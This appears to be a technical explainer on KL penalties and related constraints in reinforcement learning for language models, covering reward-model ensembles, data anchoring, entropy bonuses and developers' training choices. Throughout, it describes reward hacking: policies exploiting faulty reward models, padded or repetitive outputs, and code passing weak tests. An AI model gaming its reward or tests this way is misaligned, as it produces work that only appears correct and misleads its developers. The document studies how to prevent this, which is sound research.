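Updating the reward model can also limit over-optimisation, which shifts some of the work from constraining the policy to training the reward model. Off-policy corrected reward modelling retrains the reward model during the run so that it stays accurate on the policy's current outputs. Retraining every 100,000 samples raised GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. Both figures with retraining come from a single seed, and the KL penalty remained in place.

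### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

UWO is one of several ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the usual ones are versions of one formula. It imagines an adversary that can replace the estimated distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst outcome for the policy is an effective reward of

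−β · log E[ exp( −r/β ) ]

where the average is over the reward models' scores. When β is very large, this equals the mean score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it reduces to the pessimistic value given earlier, μ − σ²/(2β), which has the same form as UWO.

If eight reward models give a suspicious response a score of 1 and two give it −1, the mean score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

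| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score from any of the ten models. The paper still recommends it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give too little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate typically has an error of about 71% with five models. The adversary's β also need not equal the KL penalty coefficient, and a developer using a light penalty would probably want a larger β for the adversary.

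No version of the formula corrects an error that all the models share. If all ten give an overlong summary a score of 1, the formula returns 1 at every β.

Errors shared by the reward models may explain UWO's poor results in Ono and colleagues' comparison. With Pythia 1B, the policy trained with UWO scored 6.1%, well below the starting model's 15.7%, and one of its summaries repeats "help" a dozen times. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models, but three full-sized ones did no better, at 5.9%. Ono and colleagues did not report whether the reward models agreed on such summaries, so another cause is possible.

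Some methods estimate uncertainty with a single reward model, which avoids the cost of an ensemble. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to predict a range for each reward and use separate data to check how often the range is right. They treat the width of the range as noise and multiply the response's advantage by

signal variance / ( signal variance + noise variance )

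If the true differences between responses have a variance of 4 and one response's score has a noise variance of 36, that response gets a weight of 0.1. In the paper's example, a padded response gets a false score of 20 and a good one gets 8. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO makes the good response less likely. Reducing the padded response's weight would limit its advantage, but the published formula does not change how the mean is calculated, so the good response would still fall below it.

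Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they tested only the reward model, on fixed datasets, and left reinforcement learning to future work. On those datasets, the ranges were more informative than those of competing methods. A policy that exploits the reward moves away from such data, and the ranges may then stop being reliable.

These methods change the reward and leave the KL penalty in place, so the penalty still slows learning. Pessimism also lowers the reward for good but unfamiliar responses, and an ensemble requires the developer to train and run several reward models.

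### Anchoring to data

A developer can also keep the policy close to real examples instead of a reference model. One way is to penalise the forward KL, which puts the data first:

KL(data, policy) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / π(y) )

where q is the distribution of the data. The policy affects only the term −Σ q(y) · log π(y), so reducing this divergence means making real examples more likely, as ordinary pretraining does.

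For an image generator that uses flow matching, the usual training loss can play this role. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, write it as the average of

‖ v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here x₁ is a real picture, x₀ is random noise, x_t is a mixture of the two, and v is the direction the model would move the mixture. A trainer can compute this loss on real pictures and add it to the reinforcement learning loss.

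If the data have the same distribution as the reference model's outputs, the forward KL has the same average gradient as the k3 estimate in the loss. In the two-response example, the better response therefore ends at the same probabilities as with k3. At β = 0.1 its probability takes 115 units of time to reach one half, compared with 123.5 under the usual penalty and 108.2 without a penalty. The forward KL also avoids the huge updates that k3 can cause, because its examples come from the data rather than from the policy.

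The two penalties differ most for rare outputs. If the better response has a reference probability of one in a million, the usual penalty at β = 0.1 holds it to 2%, while the forward KL lets it reach 90%. An equally rare exploit with the same proxy reward would also reach 90%. Anchoring to data keeps ordinary outputs from disappearing but does little to stop strange ones from becoming common. It makes learning something new much easier than the usual penalty does, but it protects much less against gibberish and requires collecting data and training on it.

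Language-model developers have used data anchoring alongside a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues describe one such method, PPO-ptx, which also trains the policy to reproduce text from its pretraining data. This is meant to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks during reinforcement learning.

Image generators can also do well without either kind of anchor. Neupane and colleagues compared iADD, which does not use a KL penalty, with a KL-penalised variant, measuring diversity at equal reward and reward at equal diversity. The penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but iADD still had the better trade-off between reward and diversity.

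### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

An entropy bonus rewards variety and needs neither a reference model nor data. But Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy trained with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty can still write gibberish.

With an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. Unlike the formula for a KL penalty, this one doesn't include the reference model's probability, which makes fluent text likelier than random tokens. Suppose there are 10⁶⁰ good summaries with a reward of 1 and 10²³⁵ meaningless strings with a reward of 0. Good summaries make up most of the output only if exp(1/α) exceeds 10¹⁷⁵, which requires α to be below about 0.0025. At that setting, the bonus can do little to restrain an exploit with a reward slightly above 1.

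Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the entropy bonus on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models. They divided the bonus's weight by the response's length. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which works well with a KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every weight they tried. Lowering the rate to a tenth made training more stable. But a run at the lower rate with no bonus also won about half of its comparisons, up from 30–35% before training, so the slower updates probably caused the improvement.

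The results were worse for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. None of its runs beat the starting model, even at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. With a KL penalty, the same model trained well at the full rate in the same number of steps. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus therefore made learning slower without preventing over-optimisation.

Entropy tended to rise in the runs that over-optimised and fall in the successful ones, so rewarding entropy may even have made the problem worse. The two models ended at almost the same KL divergence from their reference models, yet only the larger one collapsed. Çağatan and Akgün also found the KL penalty difficult to tune. Two of their penalised runs differed only in β, but one produced good summaries and the other over-optimised.

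## When do developers keep the penalty, and when do they drop it?

Developers usually keep a KL penalty when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and often drop it when they can check outputs with a program or against a known answer. Some developers of reasoning models keep a very small coefficient and reset the reference model. The choice depends mainly on how much developers trust the reward, but also on speed and memory.

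### Learned rewards and checkable answers

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems that learn from human preferences still used a penalty against a reference model in 2026. Experiments by Ono and colleagues suggest why, since the gold reward collapsed when they used a learned reward model and set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero, the version of its R1 model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a learned reward model. It used rules to score the accuracy and format of each answer instead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. Even with a more trustworthy reward, DeepSeek kept the KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.001 with regular resets for a 32-billion-parameter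 model.

Wang and colleagues make the opposite exception by training on a learned reward model without a KL penalty. They train the policy to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the most reward it could lose relative to the best possible policy if the proxy rewards were wrong by up to a total of δ. Suppose two responses have proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and δ is 0.5. A policy that always gives the first response could lose 0.4, because the second might really be worth 1.4. A policy that gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% could lose at most 0.24. The method therefore spreads probability over several high-scoring responses, however likely they are under the reference model. In their tests, its gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO, but this does not show that the gold reward stays high if training continues.

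### What recent technical reports disclose

DeepSeek's newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes its training procedure as "fixed and unremarkable" and attributes essentially all the gains to better tasks and training environments. Most of its discussion of reinforcement learning is therefore about the quality of the reward.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO, using settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. DeepSeek scored easily checked tasks with rules or test cases. For the rest, it replaced the usual reward model with a generative one, which reasons about a response and grades it against a rubric. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and training improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a judge that shares the policy's weights may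 also share its blind spots.

When training V3.2, the model before V4, DeepSeek adjusted the KL penalty by domain, weakening or omitting it where necessary. DeepSeek adapted that pipeline for V4, and its description of V4's low-precision training mentions reference models, so it probably still used the penalty in some domains.

For V3.2, DeepSeek also corrected the gradient of the k3 estimate, whose multiplier in the loss is 1 − ρ/π instead of log(π/ρ). DeepSeek multiplied the estimate by π/π_old, the same probability ratio that PPO clips. Differentiating the product gives two terms. When π and π_old are equal, these are

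( ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ) ) + ( 1 − ρ/π ) = log(π/ρ)

The first term comes from the ratio and the second from k3. Their sum is the true multiplier, so the correction removes the enormous updates that k3 can cause.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest recent case of a developer dropping the penalty. Its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" while training the model on mathematics, science, programming and tool use, but they give no measurements to show that it did. The rewards were right-or-wrong verdicts, some of which came from judge models rather than exact checks.

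GLM-5's formula still contains a β, set to 2, but it is a cutoff for excluding tokens, not part of a KL penalty. Large training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The trainer ignores any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of β. This protects against numerical mismatch but doesn't stop the policy from drifting away from its starting point.

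A later stage of GLM-5's training covers general qualities such as factual accuracy and writing style. Its rewards combine rules, learned reward models and generative reward models. The developers consider learned reward models efficient but more open to reward hacking, and generative reward models more robust but noisier. They also use answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to make a model verbose and formulaic.

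Some objectives contain a log-ratio that looks like a KL penalty but measures distance from a different model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss named after Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For responses drawn from the current policy π_t, the loss is the average of

( (1/η) · log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − r(y) + b )²

where π is the new policy, η is a step size and b is a baseline. With the right baseline, the loss is smallest when π is proportional to π_t · exp(η · r), which is one round of the idealised training described earlier. If b is instead the average reward of the current policy, the loss equals the variance of the expression in the outer brackets plus

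( KL(π_t, π) / η )²

so it explicitly penalises moving away from π_t. But π_t changes every round. The loss keeps each update small without limiting the total distance from the original model, much as a reference reset after every round would.

All these developers publish their models' weights. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally do not publish the training objectives or coefficients of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are split over the penalty in the same way.

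### The case for omitting the penalty

If a reward is accurate, the penalty has no exploits to prevent and can only lower the policy's final reward. This reduction matters most to developers who want a model to learn long chains of reasoning that it rarely produces at first.

The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker when the coefficient is very small. At β = 0.001, the model ends up almost certain to give an answer whose reward is 1 higher than that of any alternative, even if the answer's reference probability is one in a million. The remaining reason to drop the penalty is the compute needed to run the reference model.

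Developers may also drop the penalty because they lack the memory for a reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, removed it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit on the two H100 GPUs available. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which larger developers have room for.

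Omitting the penalty can reduce the variety of strategies a model uses, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a theoretical model that chooses a strategy for each problem and then carries it out. Without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. The paper therefore keeps β positive and lets it shrink towards zero, since even a tiny penalty preserves the reference model's odds between equally good strategies.

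A developer who needs one correct answer may accept this loss of variety. It matters more if the model will generate many attempts at a hard problem, or if a later round of training depends on varied answers.

### Checkable rewards can still be exploited

A program that checks answers tests only what its author thought to check. Suppose the correct output for a programming problem is "yes" or "no", with equal probability. A program that always prints "no" will pass a single test half the time, but it will pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand tries, so developers who train models on code often add tests before training begins.

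DeepSeek took several precautions of this kind for V4.1-Flash. AI agents built programming tasks from real projects and removed any traces that could leak the solution. Other agents then attempted each task, and an inspecting agent checked their attempts for faulty tests and "hackability risks". Tasks that failed the inspection went to a repair agent. DeepSeek rechecked tasks whenever it reused them, since a new policy may find a loophole that earlier ones missed. Inspection can remove only the exploits that somebody notices, but unlike a KL penalty, it does not slow learning on sound tasks.

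Format rewards have also caused problems, as with the empty description tags and the runs in which formatting could earn more reward than correctness. Aryabhata 2's developers multiply the accuracy reward by the format reward instead of adding them, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

Rewards based on a model's own confidence are far easier to exploit. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. In one set of runs, the reward depended on whether programs passed extensive tests. In four others, it measured only how certain the model was of its tokens:

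- Self-certainty measures how far the distribution over next tokens is from uniform.
- Token entropy rewards low entropy in that distribution.
- Trajectory entropy uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model actually chose.
- Probability disparity is the gap between the two most likely tokens.

With real tests and no KL penalty, accuracy on a separate programming benchmark reached 15.4% after 100 steps, and responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens. Training remained stable with 8, 12 or 16 responses per problem. With the confidence rewards, accuracy improved at first and then fell. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and the models had become more certain of both correct and incorrect programs.

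Jin and colleagues repeated the confidence runs with a β of 0.005. The table gives each run's peak and final accuracy, with the final response length in brackets.

| Reward | Peak, no penalty | End, no penalty | Peak, β = 0.005 | End, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% (607 tokens) | 15.0% | 13.0% (1,460 tokens) |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% (8,100 tokens) | 16.0% | 12.7% (1,038 tokens) |
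| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% (8,000 tokens) | 15.3% | 14.2% (1,170 tokens) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% (8,180 tokens) | 15.9% | 14.1% (1,170 tokens) |

The penalty slowed the growth of self-certainty but did not stop the decline. It also helped less than it appears to in the first row, because the penalised run's 13.0% is from step 80 and the unpenalised run's 9.3% is from step 200. An unpenalised run with a slightly lower sampling temperature, which makes the sampled responses less varied, still scored 12.8% at step 100.

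Jin and colleagues conclude that for the other three rewards, the penalty prevented a collapse into maximum-length responses. Timing may partly explain this result too, since the unpenalised models also wrote short responses at step 100, and the long ones in the table come from steps 150 to 170. The penalised runs had slightly higher final accuracy for two of these rewards and lower accuracy for the third, token entropy.

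A β of 0.005 is probably too small to restrain the policy much. If the trainer put k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, the penalty pushes down the log-probability of a token that has become more likely with a weight of at most 0.005, while advantages are typically around 1. A larger β would only slow the policy's optimisation of a reward that has little to do with correct code.

The damage was also harder to undo the longer that training ran. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them on real tests for another 40 steps. The model from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on tests from the beginning. The model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. By then its responses to a problem had become so alike that comparing them gave it little to learn from.

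### What limits the policy when the penalty is gone

Without a penalty, the size and number of the updates still limit how far a policy can move. In *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, β is zero, the learning rate is 0.000001 and training lasts at most 1,000 steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so such a run can move a weight by only about 0.001 in total. But many small changes in the same direction can still greatly alter a model's behaviour.

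Clipping limits each update relative to the previous policy, but it may have no effect in some of these runs. GLM-5's reasoning stage is entirely on-policy, meaning that each update uses responses from the latest policy. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the old and new probabilities are equal when it computes the gradient, so their ratio is 1, which is within GLM-5's bounds of 0.8 and 1.28. Clipping can take effect when the trainer reuses a batch or when responses come from an older policy, as in GLM-5's training on long agent tasks.

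Reusing batches can make some restraint on the policy necessary. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO received rewards rarely and only at the end of a task. Without a KL term, their error increased during training. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.04 stabilised them, but because these models had no pretrained reference, the term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. It therefore did not tie the policy to its starting point.

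Jin and colleagues got a different result with a pretrained model and real tests. Three passes over each batch, with clipping but no KL penalty, raised final accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%. When token entropy was the reward, three passes lowered final accuracy from 13.9% to 8.3%.

On-policy training also tends to find solutions close to the starting model, because it can reinforce only what the policy already produces. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p₀, the nearest policy that always solves it is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, at a distance of

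log( 1 / p₀ )

For a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, that is 1.4 nats, however long the answer is. Real training doesn't find exactly this policy, but Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning ended closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did. The further a model had moved, the more it had forgotten of its earlier skills, and the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

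In another experiment that Lambert describes, researchers trained a model to navigate with absolute directions, such as "north", and then tested it with relative ones, such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

These results concern forgetting and generalisation, but a policy can exploit a faulty reward without moving far. The confidence runs by Jin and colleagues had every restraint described here: on-policy samples, one pass over each batch, a learning rate of 0.000001 and at most 200 steps. The models still collapsed. The same settings worked well with real tests, so omitting the penalty was safe mainly because of the quality of the reward.

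### Restoring lost skills after training

GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both use KL divergence in a later stage of training, with different models as the reference. GLM-5's developers found that training on one goal after another can erode skills learned earlier. In the final stage, they take the best-trained checkpoints from the previous stages as teachers. The policy generates a response to a prompt from one teacher's training set, and each token's advantage is

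log( teacher's probability / policy's probability )

This is the k1 estimate with its sign reversed, so the stage amounts to training with a KL penalty as the only reward. The reference is now a model that has already learned the task. GLM-5's developers first let the policy learn without a penalty, then pull it back towards its earlier skills.

DeepSeek used the same idea to merge more than ten specialist models into DeepSeek-V4, minimising a weighted sum of the policy's divergences from them. It found that estimating the divergence from sampled tokens alone made the gradients noisy and often destabilised training. It therefore compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which takes more computation and memory.

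This stage can restore a skill that one of the teachers still has, but it cannot remove an exploit that a teacher has learned. If a specialist earned its reward by exploiting weak tests, the merged model learns to do the same. A penalty against the original model would have made the exploit harder for the specialist to learn.
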